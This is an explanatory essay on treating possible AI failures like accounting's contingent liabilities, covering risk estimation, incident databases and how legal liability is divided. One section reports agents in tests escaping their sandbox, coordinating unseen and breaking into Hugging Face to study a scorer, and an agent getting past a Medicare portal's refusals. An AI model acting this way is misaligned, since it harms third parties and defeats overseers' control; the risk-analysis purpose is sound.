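# Contingent liability as a guide to how much evaluation and caution an AI system needs

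## What a contingent liability is and how the idea is applied to AI

A contingent liability is a possible loss that falls due only if an uncertain event occurs. For example, a company facing a lawsuit will owe damages only if the court finds against it. Accountants have had rules for such losses for half a century, because a company that reported only its certain debts could look financially stronger than it is. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have begun to treat the damage an AI system could do in a similar way, as a liability that the organisation running the system already has, though it may never have to pay. On this view, the organisation should estimate the cost of the system's worst plausible failure, weight that cost by the failure's probability, and use the result to decide how thoroughly to test the system, how far to restrict it and where people should be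 able to take over.

### The accounting rules

The US rules go back to a 1975 statement by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes accounting standards for American companies. The statement, excerpted in PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* (1975), sorted uncertain losses into three classes by the chance that a future event will confirm them. A loss is probable if the event is likely, remote if the chance is slight, and reasonably possible anywhere in between. The same classes remain in FASB's current rulebook, under ASC 450-20.

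A company charges a loss against profit if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If the loss is only reasonably possible, or is probable but cannot be reasonably estimated, the company describes it in the notes to its accounts. It can normally leave out a remote loss. FASB did not assign percentages to these classes. In practice, according to Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, "probable" means a chance of at least 70% and "remote" means 10% or less.

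Companies in many other countries follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Its *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37) separates provisions, which a company books, from contingent liabilities, which it only discloses. It need not disclose a contingent liability if the chance of paying is remote. IAS 37 defines "probable" as more likely than not, so a company books a provision only if the chance of paying is above 50%. Under IAS 37 the term "contingent liability" covers only items the company has not booked, while American accountants also use it for booked losses.

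Suppose a delivery company's van injures a cyclist in March, the cyclist sues, and the case is still open when the company closes its books in December. The company's lawyers estimate damages of $4 million if it loses. If we use 70% and 10% as the American limits and count 5% as remote under both sets of rules, the accounting treatment depends on the chance of losing as follows.

| Chance of losing the case | US rules (ASC 450-20) | International rules (IAS 37) |
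|---|---|---|
| 80% | Book $4 million | Book $4 million |
| 60% | Disclose in the notes | Book $4 million |
| 30% | Disclose in the notes | Disclose in the notes |
| 5% | No entry required | No entry required |

A single dispute can fall into more than one class. FASB illustrated this with a tax case in which a company would probably owe $2 million and might owe $8 million more, depending on how the court read the law. The company books the $2 million and discloses the other $8 million if that further loss is reasonably possible. When a company can estimate only a range, and no figure in it is a better estimate than any other, American practice is to book the lowest figure. PwC's *US GAAP* gives a lawsuit example in which the company books $15 million for that reason. The booked amount can therefore be well below what the company might end up paying.

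The IASB is revising IAS 37, but the changes do not affect the points above. On 18 November 2026 it was still working through its November 2024 proposals, and its decisions so far are tentative (IASB, 2026). A staff paper, IASB's *Plan for completing redeliberations* (2026), shows that these decisions concern the test for a present obligation, the costs to include and the rate for discounting future payments. The requirement of a past event remains in place.

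### Where the AI use departs from accounting

That requirement is the first point where the analogy with AI fails. The delivery company's vans will probably injure someone next year as well, and with a large enough fleet the company can forecast roughly how often and at what cost. Deloitte cites this case from the US rules, under which a fleet owner should not accrue for future injuries even if it can reasonably estimate the losses. Insurers argued that they could predict hurricane losses from past frequencies, but they could not accrue for those losses either, because an insurer has incurred nothing until the storm strikes.

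Strictly, an AI failure that has not happened is not a contingent liability under IAS 37, just as next year's accidents are not. Deploying the system is not the required past event, because the IASB counts only obligations that exist independently of the company's future conduct, and the company can still switch the system off or run it differently. Applied to future AI failures, the term is therefore a metaphor for a forecast. Accountants exclude these failures because the company can still avoid the loss, which is also why the forecast is worth making.

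Accountants also leave out remote losses, however large, but applying the idea to AI deliberately includes them. Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies* recounts that in July 2010, after investors complained that companies told them too little about contingencies, FASB proposed that companies disclose certain remote losses with a potentially severe impact. It abandoned the project in July 2012. The existing rule is defensible in a financial report, where a list of every improbable disaster would make it hard to find the few items that readers need. In deciding how to run an AI system, leaving out remote losses would defeat the purpose. Frequent errors tend to show up in ordinary testing and in complaints, but a failure with a 1% chance each year of costing $50 million may not show up anywhere until it happens. It would not appear in the accounts either, yet it costs $500,000 a year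 on average.

Accountants count unlikely losses under some rules other than those for contingent liabilities. A company measuring a liability at fair value has to include outcomes that are less than probable, and American lenders record the losses they expect on loans before those losses reach the "probable" threshold. The AI framework is named after the contingency rules, but its calculations are closer to these other methods.

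### The framework in four steps

Suppose a hypothetical company uses an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, to pay its suppliers' invoices. The company needs to assess the *configured system*, which is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting of use. If the company raises the largest sum the agent may pay without approval, it has a different configured system, even though the model is the same.

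A *failure* is the system doing something wrong. An agent might accept a forged email that gives new bank details for a supplier, and pay a thief. *Harm* is the damage a failure causes if nothing stops it. If the bank holds the transfer and a clerk cancels it, the company has had a failure but no harm. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating whole AI systems, makes the same distinction by dividing a loss into the failure, its progression to harm, and the severity of that harm. *Severity* is the size of the damage once harm occurs, in money or another stated unit. *Exposure* is the number of decisions or people, or the amount of money, that a failure could affect before someone stops it. If the forged details stay on file for a month, the exposure is every payment to that supplier during that month. *Expected loss* is probability multiplied by severity, summed over the ways of failing.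 It is the average loss over many repetitions.

With these terms the framework runs as follows.

1. Name the worst plausible failure, the most damaging one for which somebody can write down a specific and credible chain of causes. The forged email is a candidate. "The agent somehow ruins the company" is not.
2. Estimate what that failure would cost at the scale at which the organisation uses the system, including losses that fall on other people.
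3. Weight the cost by the probability of the failure turning into harm.
4. Set the amount of evaluation, the limits on deployment and the human fallbacks to match.

Scale matters at the second step because a failure rate that looks negligible for one decision may be significant over a year of decisions. Accountants reason this way about product warranties. Any single item will probably never be returned, but under IAS 37 the company considers the whole class of items and records a provision if some claims are probable across the class. An agent that makes 100,000 payments a year, with a 1 in 50,000 chance of misdirecting each, will misdirect two a year on average. A single fault that affects many payments at once is a separate and worse problem because the losses arrive together.

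In the third step, multiplying by a small probability can make a loss that would close the company look like a modest annual sum, so the assessment has to show the unweighted cost alongside the weighted one. *R-BED* explicitly distinguishes between expected, stressed and tail loss. A *stressed loss* is the loss in one stated severe but plausible scenario, whatever its probability, and a *tail loss* is the average loss in the worst small share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. The weighted cost of the worst failure is only one part of the system's full expected loss, and many small routine errors may together add more.

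The fourth step has no counterpart in the accounting rules. Recording a loss under ASC 450-20 doesn't set money aside or prevent accidents, and Deloitte quotes the standard at some length on this point because companies so often misunderstand it. The AI figure is only worth computing if a larger one changes what the company does. For example, the company might run more tests with forged invoices, lower the payment ceiling, or have a clerk telephone the supplier before any bank details change. Each of these measures alters the probability or the exposure, so the company must then redo the estimate.

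### One model, two uses

The framework ties caution to how a model is used, because the consequences of a mistake depend on the task. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) describes an assistant that receives several requests in one morning, including one to rewrite a meeting note and another to decide whether to execute an action on a customer's account. A mistake in the note leaves the user with a sentence to rewrite, while a mistake on the account may mean the assistant does something nobody authorised. A benchmark that averages the two tasks into a single accuracy score hides this difference, which matters to the operator.

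In a hypothetical case, the same model handles 10,000 requests of each kind a month and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, so each use produces ten errors. If a bad note costs $5 of somebody's time and a wrong account action costs $2,000 to put right, the monthly losses are $50 for the notes and $20,000 for the account actions. Halving the error rate would save $25 a month on the notes and $10,000 on the account actions, so a test programme too expensive to justify for the notes could easily pay for itself on the account actions.

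Abbas and colleagues build this into a formula that starts with a system's usefulness and subtracts the costs of running it, of retries, of human review, and of each failure that can be priced, weighted by its probability. They use fixed caps for harms that have no defensible price. They also suggest dividing permissions as a cheaper remedy than a better model. For example, a support-centre assistant may be allowed to draft the explanation of a refund but not to issue the refund.

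The name of a task, however, is a poor guide to its stakes, which depend on what the system has permission to do and what other people or programs will do with its output. A note-taker that emails its summaries automatically could send the board's discussion of a takeover to the wrong mailing list. If a second program carries out the action items in the notes, the note-taker indirectly causes account actions. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, a Casualty Actuarial Society magazine article, describes a hypothetical agent that writes on behalf of an insurance claims adjuster, misreads a shared inbox and emails a legally binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant.

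The model still matters because a defect in it can appear in every system built on it, and a developer with thousands of customers may face an exposure that no single customer can see. Evidence about the model helps in making the estimate for each use, but it isn't enough on its own to determine how much caution that use needs.

### The framing in writing on AI

The framing has no evident founding text. The phrase appears in a June 2026 newsletter by Reichwein (2026), a consultant whose firm promotes hardware controls for AI agents. He warns of a "contingent liability bubble" building up in companies that replace staff with agents. A vendor's newsletter shows little more than that people use the phrase, but this use is instructive because it runs against the framework. Reichwein holds that the risk from agents is impossible to price because the systems change, their reasoning is opaque and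 their faults spread. He concludes that companies should skip the estimate and block unauthorised actions outright. He also urges them to acknowledge the exposure in their filings and reserves. Companies can disclose it, but ASC 450-20 bars them from accruing for general business risks.

Research papers from 2026 describe much of this method without using the phrase "contingent liability". *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) proposes that organisations calculate the expected annual loss from an AI use at its proposed scope before expanding it, where their policy calls for this. Under the same proposal, no projected benefit can offset a failed check. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives each use a "failure budget", which severe failures use up faster than mild ones. For its strictest class, it proposes tolerating an undetected failure rate of 0.1%, though this threshold would need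 to be justified by the losses in a particular use.

A separate literature uses "liability" in the legal sense, to mean responsibility for damage. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about safety practices at AI laboratories makes it hard to verify safety claims or establish liability. Both the legal and accounting senses are relevant when companies report to investors. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), one developer of AI agents has warned investors that it may face claims over its agents' autonomous actions even where a customer configured or supervised the agent. The developer has no liability to record for acts its agents have not yet committed. If an agent causes damage and a claim becomes likely enough, the ordinary accounting rules apply.

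## Choosing the worst plausible failure

The calculation starts from a single failure, so the choice of that failure largely decides the result. For the agent that pays suppliers' invoices, a typical failure is paying a $900 invoice twice, after which the supplier points out the mistake and a clerk gets the money back. A company that plans only for that will conclude that the agent needs little testing. The worst conceivable failure is that the agent somehow empties every account and the company collapses along with its suppliers. Planning for that would rule out almost any system that can move money, because anyone can imagine a way for such a system to cause ruin.

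The worst plausible failure lies between the two. It needs a specific and credible chain of causes, and "credible" needs a clear definition, or people will apply it to whatever they already expected. A usable standard is that each link in the chain must have happened somewhere or been shown to be possible in a test.

### Testing a chain link by link

For the forged supplier email, the test looks like this.

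| Link in the chain | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A thief emails the company in a supplier's name and gives new bank details | This has happened to many companies that use no AI |
| The agent accepts the email and changes the supplier's record | The company sends forged emails to a test copy of the agent, and it accepts some |
| The agent pays the supplier's invoices into the thief's account for a month | Wrong bank details have stayed on file that long before, here or at another company |
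| The thief moves the money before the bank can recall it | This has happened in ordinary payment fraud |

Only the second link is specific to AI, and the company can check it with little effort. Evidence for the others can come from older technology. For example, the faulty trading program that cost the broker Knight Capital over $400 million in 2012 shows that software can lose a fortune before anyone stops it.

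The test can pass implausible scenarios and exclude plausible ones. Links that pass separately may not connect, so the planner also has to explain how each one leads to the next in the system as configured. Even a chain that passes at every link can be extremely unlikely if it is long, and the probability estimate should account for that. The test also excludes anything that has never happened, unless somebody has produced it in a trial, so an unsupported link is a reason to run an experiment before dropping the scenario.

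Bank supervisors work to a similar standard. In a stress test, a supervisor specifies a hypothetical recession, including falls in output, house prices and share prices, and each bank works out how much it would lose and whether its capital would cover the loss. The usual phrase for such a scenario is "severe but plausible", which *R-BED* also uses to define stressed loss. The organisation lists the scenario's assumptions and asks whether it could withstand the loss.

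Supervisors have two advantages over AI planners. Past recessions give them a rough idea of how bad a severe one gets, whereas AI agents have not been making payments long enough to leave a comparable record. A supervisor also writes the scenario for the banks, while an organisation that wants to deploy an AI system will often write its own. That organisation has an incentive to choose a mild scenario, since a milder failure calls for less testing.

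### Finding candidates

Engineers have long used two methods for finding such chains, and both apply to AI agents. In the first, failure mode analysis, they list a system's parts and ask how each could go wrong and what would follow. The invoice agent reads emails, matches invoices to orders, looks up bank details and sends payments. For example, it might send a payment twice if the bank's confirmation arrives late and the agent tries again. This method covers ordinary failures thoroughly, but because it examines the parts one at a time, it tends to miss harm that occurs only when several fail together.

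Fault-tree analysis works backwards from the harm. Suppose the company has lost a month of payments to its largest supplier and cannot recover them. For that to happen, the bank details must have been wrong and nobody can have noticed. That could happen if the clerk who reviews payments compares them with the same supplier record that the agent changed. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several decisions, copies or safeguards fail together. The drawback of the method is that somebody has to think of the harm first.

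Planners can also search records of what has gone wrong elsewhere. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of reported harms involving AI, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news outlets. An incident may supply a whole scenario or only one link in a chain of events. For example, ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request and then could not reverse the change. A place on a waiting list may be a small loss, but the case documents an agent harming a third party through a step its user had not approved, and the same link could appear in a scenario about payments.

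### What RealHarm collected

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites, and kept 68. They included only cases where the system exchanged text with a user, the incident could harm the deployer (the organisation using the system), and all or large parts of the exact conversation were public. They also wrote a corrected version of each conversation, which brought the dataset to 136 entries.

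False or invented information was the most common hazard, accounting for over a third of the incidents. The team traced 76% of incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to technical faults. The deployer changed nothing in 69% of cases, patched the system in 19% and shut it down in 12%. The main harm was damage to the deployer's reputation in 87% of cases and legal liability in about 10%. Financial loss was the main harm in only two incidents. In one of them, a factual error by Google's Bard chatbot in a promotional video contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company.

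These figures are an unreliable guide to how often each kind of failure happens, because of how the cases were selected. If the invoice company read them as frequencies, it would conclude that an AI system is about thirty times as likely to embarrass its owner as to cost it money. But a customer insulted by a chatbot can publish a screenshot, while a company that pays the wrong supplier has little reason to tell anyone. The review also excluded agents that move money unless they worked as chatbots. Publicity affected the severity ratings too, because the team counted negative coverage in major international media as a sign of high severity. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards public incidents and warn against treating the collection as a quantitative benchmark.

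Automatic collection doesn't remove this bias. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) records a fault that lasted about four hours and caused only inconvenience. Yet when a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier the same year, the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). A monitor that relies on news could not have picked it up before then.

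The bias distorts estimates of frequency more than it affects the plausibility test. One well-documented case, however unrepresentative, is enough to show that a link can happen. The planner can conclude much less from finding no case, especially about failures that companies can keep private.

### Three routes to harm

RealHarm contains only cases of misbehaviour, so it leaves out the harm that systems cause when they work as their owners intend. *R-BED* separates three routes to harm: failure, intended behaviour and misuse. A search for the worst plausible failure should cover all three, although only the first is strictly a failure.

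An agent that reads a $1,200 invoice as $12,000 and pays it has failed. An agent can also cause harm by behaving as intended. Suppose the company tells it to reject any invoice without an order number. The agent applies the rule perfectly, and a small supplier whose invoices never carry one goes unpaid for three months and closes. No accuracy test would reveal the problem. Misuse is the use of the system for a purpose its owner did not intend, such as when a clerk gets the agent to pay a company he secretly owns.

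Each route needs its own evidence. Testing whether the agent does what it should will reveal failures. To assess intended behaviour, the company has to study how correct decisions affect people. For misuse, it has to ask who would gain from an attack and how hard they would try. Attackers adapt to the system and its defences, so *R-BED* treats the result of a misuse test as valid only for the version of the system and the level of effort tested. Some scenarios combine routes, such as the forged supplier email, which is attempted misuse that succeeds through a failure. The company should count that loss only once.

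### Leaving safeguards out at first

The organisation should choose its worst plausible failure based on *inherent risk*, which is the risk before it credits any safeguards. *Residual risk* is what remains after it credits safeguards that it has tested. A clerk may catch the forged email, but the organisation should ignore that when choosing the scenario.

Otherwise a safeguard can hide the scenario that justifies it. If the company assumes the clerk's check works, the forged email drops off the list. Nobody then tests whether the clerk catches forgeries, and a manager looking for savings may cut the check because it no longer seems to protect against anything.

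Safeguards can also work much worse than their owners expect. Le Jeune and colleagues ran their 68 harmful conversations through ten moderation systems, which screen messages for unwanted content. Three widely available commercial services flagged between 10% and 50% of the conversations. General-purpose language models did better when given the team's own list of hazards, and GPT-4o flagged 90%, although the team had drawn up that list from the same incidents. The researchers work for Giskard AI, which sells AI testing and so has a commercial interest in showing that existing safeguards fall short.

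Inherent risk still depends on the job the company intends to give the agent. An agent that only drafts payments carries less inherent risk than one that sends them. A payment ceiling is harder to classify because it both defines the job and limits the damage. A cautious company would leave the ceiling out of the first assessment unless it has shown that something outside the model, such as the bank, enforces the ceiling.

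Later, the person approving the deployment compares the residual risk with the loss the organisation is prepared to accept. A good safeguard lowers the residual risk but, under *R-BED*, not the inherent classification. The scenario therefore stays on the list, and the company has to keep its evidence for the safeguard up to date.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Two incidents from 2026 help show how well this kind of planning would have worked. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in these tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's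 own research clusters.

On the same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

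A planner in July 2025 could have given evidence for several steps in this chain. OpenAI notes that AI systems were already cheating on their tasks a decade ago. Most of the test questions that the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and badly designed questions are a common problem in testing. OpenAI had also built an environment to isolate the agents' actions from the outside world, so it had evidently considered that the agents might reach the outside world.

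The planner would probably have missed the scale. A chain written in 2025 would most likely have had one agent leaving its environment, with exposure limited to whatever that agent could reach. Hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries through the same internal service is a common-cause failure with a much larger exposure. Some of the public concern at the time was about misuse instead. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, Information Age reported on a campaign group's fear that it would help people make biological weapons.

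OpenAI had a chance to correct any such list of scenarios before the attack. In late May 2026, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. By then, steps in a failure scenario that a planner might have doubted in 2025 had happened inside the company, so planners should revise their list whenever they learn of such an observation.

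All of this happened during testing, and OpenAI did not intend to release the main model involved. A framework that uses the possible loss to decide how much testing to do must therefore also count the losses that testing can cause, which may exceed those from the finished product. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards. It later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT. Anyone who assumed those protections were in place when choosing the scenario would have overlooked testing, where they were absent.

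Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and The Record, in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, expected the case to raise questions about liability. Outside testers face a similar risk of liability. AAP reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 unsanctioned actions in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The invoice company would take the same risk on a small scale if it sent forged invoices to an agent that still had access to the real bank account.

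### The Medicare portal

The other incident came a few weeks earlier and did less damage. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site refused some of its requests, but the agent got past the refusal and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI said this incident also happened during "an internal evaluation".

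According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, documents that a minister later tabled in parliament show that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. The agency rated the impact as low.

Planners at OpenAI and Services Australia would probably have made different mistakes. At OpenAI, a planner who judged the task by its description, looking up health spending, might have named a wrong answer as the worst outcome. Working backwards from the harm would have been better, because an agent with open internet access can reach systems it has no permission to use. At Services Australia, a break-in to an ageing public website belonged on any list of plausible failures, but the planner would most likely have pictured a criminal looking for patient records. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy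 Controls Need Work* describes an audit that found the agency's privacy incidents rose from 3,646 in 2020–21 to 11,413 in 2024–25, largely because of malicious actors.

A planner who expects the wrong kind of intruder can still estimate the damage correctly, but may look for the wrong warning signs. Services Australia did not notice the agent. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

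A planner can still use a minor incident to build part of a worse scenario. In the Medicare case, an agent entered a government health website after a refusal. The planner could estimate the size of the harm from the 2024 attack on MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, which Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) mentions. That attack exposed the information of around 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration. To combine the two cases, the planner would have to show that an agent could get into a particular system that holds patient records.

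Whether anyone "would have listed" either incident also depends on how broadly they describe failures. "An agent under test gets past a barrier and enters somebody else's system" covers both, but it is too vague for anyone to estimate the loss, which depends on whose system it is and what it contains. The loss can be estimated for "Agents break into Hugging Face to study a scorer", but almost nobody would have thought of that case. A sensible compromise is to write the broad version first, then work out several specific cases under it.

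### When nobody thinks of the failure

A sceptic can object that the figure reflects what the planners can imagine more than how dangerous the system is. It leaves out any failure that nobody thinks of, and two teams could reach very different figures for the same agent. The Hugging Face case gives the objection some support, and OpenAI warns that "Future incidents may not resemble this one".

Incident records and outside reviewers reduce the problem by revealing failures that the planners had not considered. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier training and testing and found the Medicare breach. Information Age reports that by the time of the Australian hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most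 serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing the work.

Neither source makes the list complete. Records cover only past events that somebody chose to write down. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI after the event, with a limited scope, and the company could redact non-public information. Reviewers working under such limits may explain one incident well but be unable to predict the next.

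The invoice company can at least depend less on its own staff. It could pay a fraud investigator to propose attacks on the agent, and ask its bank which payment frauds have cost other customers most. If it also records who drew up the list, when, and which scenarios they rejected, a later reviewer can see which scenarios they didn't consider.

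## Whose losses count

After the company has chosen its worst plausible failure, it has to work out what that failure would cost, which depends on whose losses it includes. Suppose the small supplier that closed after the agent rejected its invoices for three months was worth $400,000 to its owner. The company still owes the invoices, and it might owe another $2,000 in interest for paying late. The company's *legal liability*, the extra amount a court would make it pay, is then $2,000, while the harm is $400,000.

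Sometimes a firm loses more than everyone else does, as when Google's Bard error hurt the company's shareholders but did hardly any damage to anyone else. More often the firm's losses are smaller than the harm it causes, and a firm that considers only its own losses will take too little care.

### How the bill shrinks

Many victims never sue. Somebody who loses $300 by following a chatbot's advice would spend more than that on a lawyer. Others, such as a job applicant who receives a standard rejection letter, never learn that an AI system harmed them.

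Victims who do sue have to prove what caused the loss. The Casualty Actuarial Society article on AI agents points out that these agents leave little record of what they did and may not behave the same way twice. One agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, and it was hard to work out why. An outsider suing the company would usually have even less evidence.

Contracts further reduce what a company owes for harm. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), companies that sell legal help from AI systems often limit their liability in their terms. Many of them are also young and have little money, yet they can serve thousands of users cheaply, so one systematic error can harm thousands.

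Suppose such a start-up gives 10,000 users the wrong deadline for filing a claim, and each loses $5,000.

| What happens | Amount still payable |
|---|---|
| 10,000 users lose $5,000 each | $50 million |
| One user in five sues | $10 million |
| Half of those who sue prove the cause | $5 million |
| The contract limits each claim to $1,500 | $1.5 million |
| The start-up has only $1 million | $1 million |

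The start-up pays for 2% of the harm. Fixing one cause of the shortfall may not help if another remains. If a court struck out the contract limit, the start-up would owe $5 million, but its users would still collect only $1 million in total.

Damages also leave out some losses. Law professor Gabriel Weil explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that American awards for a death generally omit what the life was worth to the person who died. The awards therefore tend to be lower than the roughly $10 million per life that US regulators use.

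### When the firm cannot pay

Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* if it does not have enough assets to pay the damages it owes. A firm worth $1 billion that has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm exposes the public to an expected harm of $1 billion a year. The firm's own expected loss is only $10 million a year, because it cannot lose more than the $1 billion it has. Even if the victims collected everything the firm owned, their expected uncompensated losses would be $990 million a year.

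The firm's incentive to prevent the disaster is too weak by the same factor. Suppose a $50 million test programme would halve the probability of the disaster. The programme would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the firm only $5 million, so a firm that counted only its own losses would turn it down.

Suppose the firm could instead limit how widely it deploys the system, which would halve the size of the disaster to $50 billion. The public would again gain $500 million a year, but the firm would gain nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it. As Weil writes in a Noema essay, once a harm is large enough to ruin a company, any further increase doesn't affect its finances. Insolvency therefore weakens a firm's incentive to make a disaster less likely, and can remove its incentive to make the disaster smaller.

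Managers may be more careful than this arithmetic implies, because they would lose their jobs and reputations if the firm failed. But if a disaster is already large enough to ruin the firm, making it a hundred times larger would add little to this personal incentive.

Whether the largest AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers the question for damages of about $20 billion, most of which insurers could feasibly cover. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States, and doubts that any single AI firm could pay for a catastrophe on that scale. A developer's market value also overstates what victims could collect, since the disaster would probably lower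 its share price.

### Developer or deployer

In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia issued an early ruling on who pays for such an error. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) use the case in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* as their example of an unreliable AI system.

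The tribunal held the deployer liable, but its decision does not bind other courts. Few travellers would pursue an airline over C$650, the sum in this case, so many similar errors probably never reach a tribunal.

The Casualty Actuarial Society article reports that no jurisdiction treats an AI agent as a legal person, so responsibility falls on the people or companies behind it. That principle leaves open how the deployer and the developer should divide the liability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants. The court accepted that Workday, as well as the employers who used its software, could be directly liable. In May 2025 the court certified the case as a nationwide collective action, which lets many people pursue a claim that few would bring alone.

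The claims have since become more serious. Trout and colleagues cite lawsuits from 2025 and 2026 over deaths and over AI systems practising law without a licence. A lawsuit is only a claim, so these cases do not yet show how courts will divide the losses.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems and does not require victims to prove that the producer was negligent. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to establish that operators were at fault, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025. American courts often require proof of negligence, which they may judge by weighing the cost of a precaution against the expected harm (the Hand formula).

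If the developer or the deployer is insolvent, the rule for dividing liability can decide how much victims are paid. Suppose a failure causes $10 million of harm, and a court puts 80% of the fault on a bankrupt deployer and 20% on a solvent developer. Weil explains that under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole judgment from either company. They would get $10 million from the developer. Some American states instead limit each defendant's liability to its own share, and there the victims would get $2 million.

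### When a liable operator checks more

Making one party pay changes how both parties behave. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, build a mathematical model of an expert, such as a doctor, who uses an AI system to decide whether to do something risky. The expert is the deployer, which they call the *operator*.

In their illustrative example, an operation brings the doctor a benefit of 4. In 30% of cases it turns out badly, harming the patient by 20 and the doctor's reputation by 4. A safe treatment brings no benefit and does no harm. The AI system reports whether the operation would go well. Its report is correct when the system is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it is unreliable. The doctor can check reports at a cost of 0.2 each, and checking exposes 80% of the unreliable ones. The developer can pay to make its system more reliable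 than the existing technology, but buyers cannot see whether it has done so.

If the doctor must pay for the harm, she treats the patient's loss as her own. Under these values, she checks a favourable report when the system is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range, she chooses the safe treatment whatever the system reports. Above it, she doesn't check because checking costs more than it saves. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it pays no damages and cannot charge extra for an improvement nobody can see.

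If the developer must pay, it invests in accuracy. The doctor then operates whenever the report is favourable, without checking, because her expected reputational loss before seeing the report is 1.2 (30% of 4), well below the benefit of 4.

Operator liability can therefore be the better rule only when it leads the operator to check and those checks are worth their cost. With the illustrative values, the better rule changes at a baseline reliability of about 65%. Below that level, provided the system is good enough to use at all, the doctor's checks are worth more than the developer's extra investment, while above it they are worth less. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as the technology improves.

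They also consider making the operator liable unless she checks. This can lead to too much checking, since a check protects her from a lawsuit even when it does little for the patient. The rule also requires that a court be able to verify that she checked. Better checking can backfire too, because a developer that knows doctors catch most errors has less reason to prevent them.

The model is theoretical, and it assumes that whoever is liable can pay in full. Its conclusion also depends on buyers being unable to see how accurate the system is. When accuracy is public, the developer can charge more for a better system, and operator liability gives both sides the right incentives. This supports having independent evaluations whose results buyers can trust. If the invoice company cannot see such results, it has to test the agent itself, because the developer may have little reason to improve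 it.

Dividing liability between the developer and the deployer does not reduce the harm. If each counts only what it would owe, neither counts the losses that no court would make either of them pay.

### Charging for disasters that did not happen

Ordinary damages compensate a victim for what happened, so they cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt the firm or leave no working courts. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have been much worse, the court would also charge the firm for the larger risk it took.

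In the AXRP interview, Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. The expected deaths are 100 from the first risk and, with a world population of 8 billion, 8,000 from the second. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $81 billion. The courts would spread this sum over the smaller cases that victims can bring. As Weil understands it, insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, so it would take at least nine such cases to keep each charge insurable.

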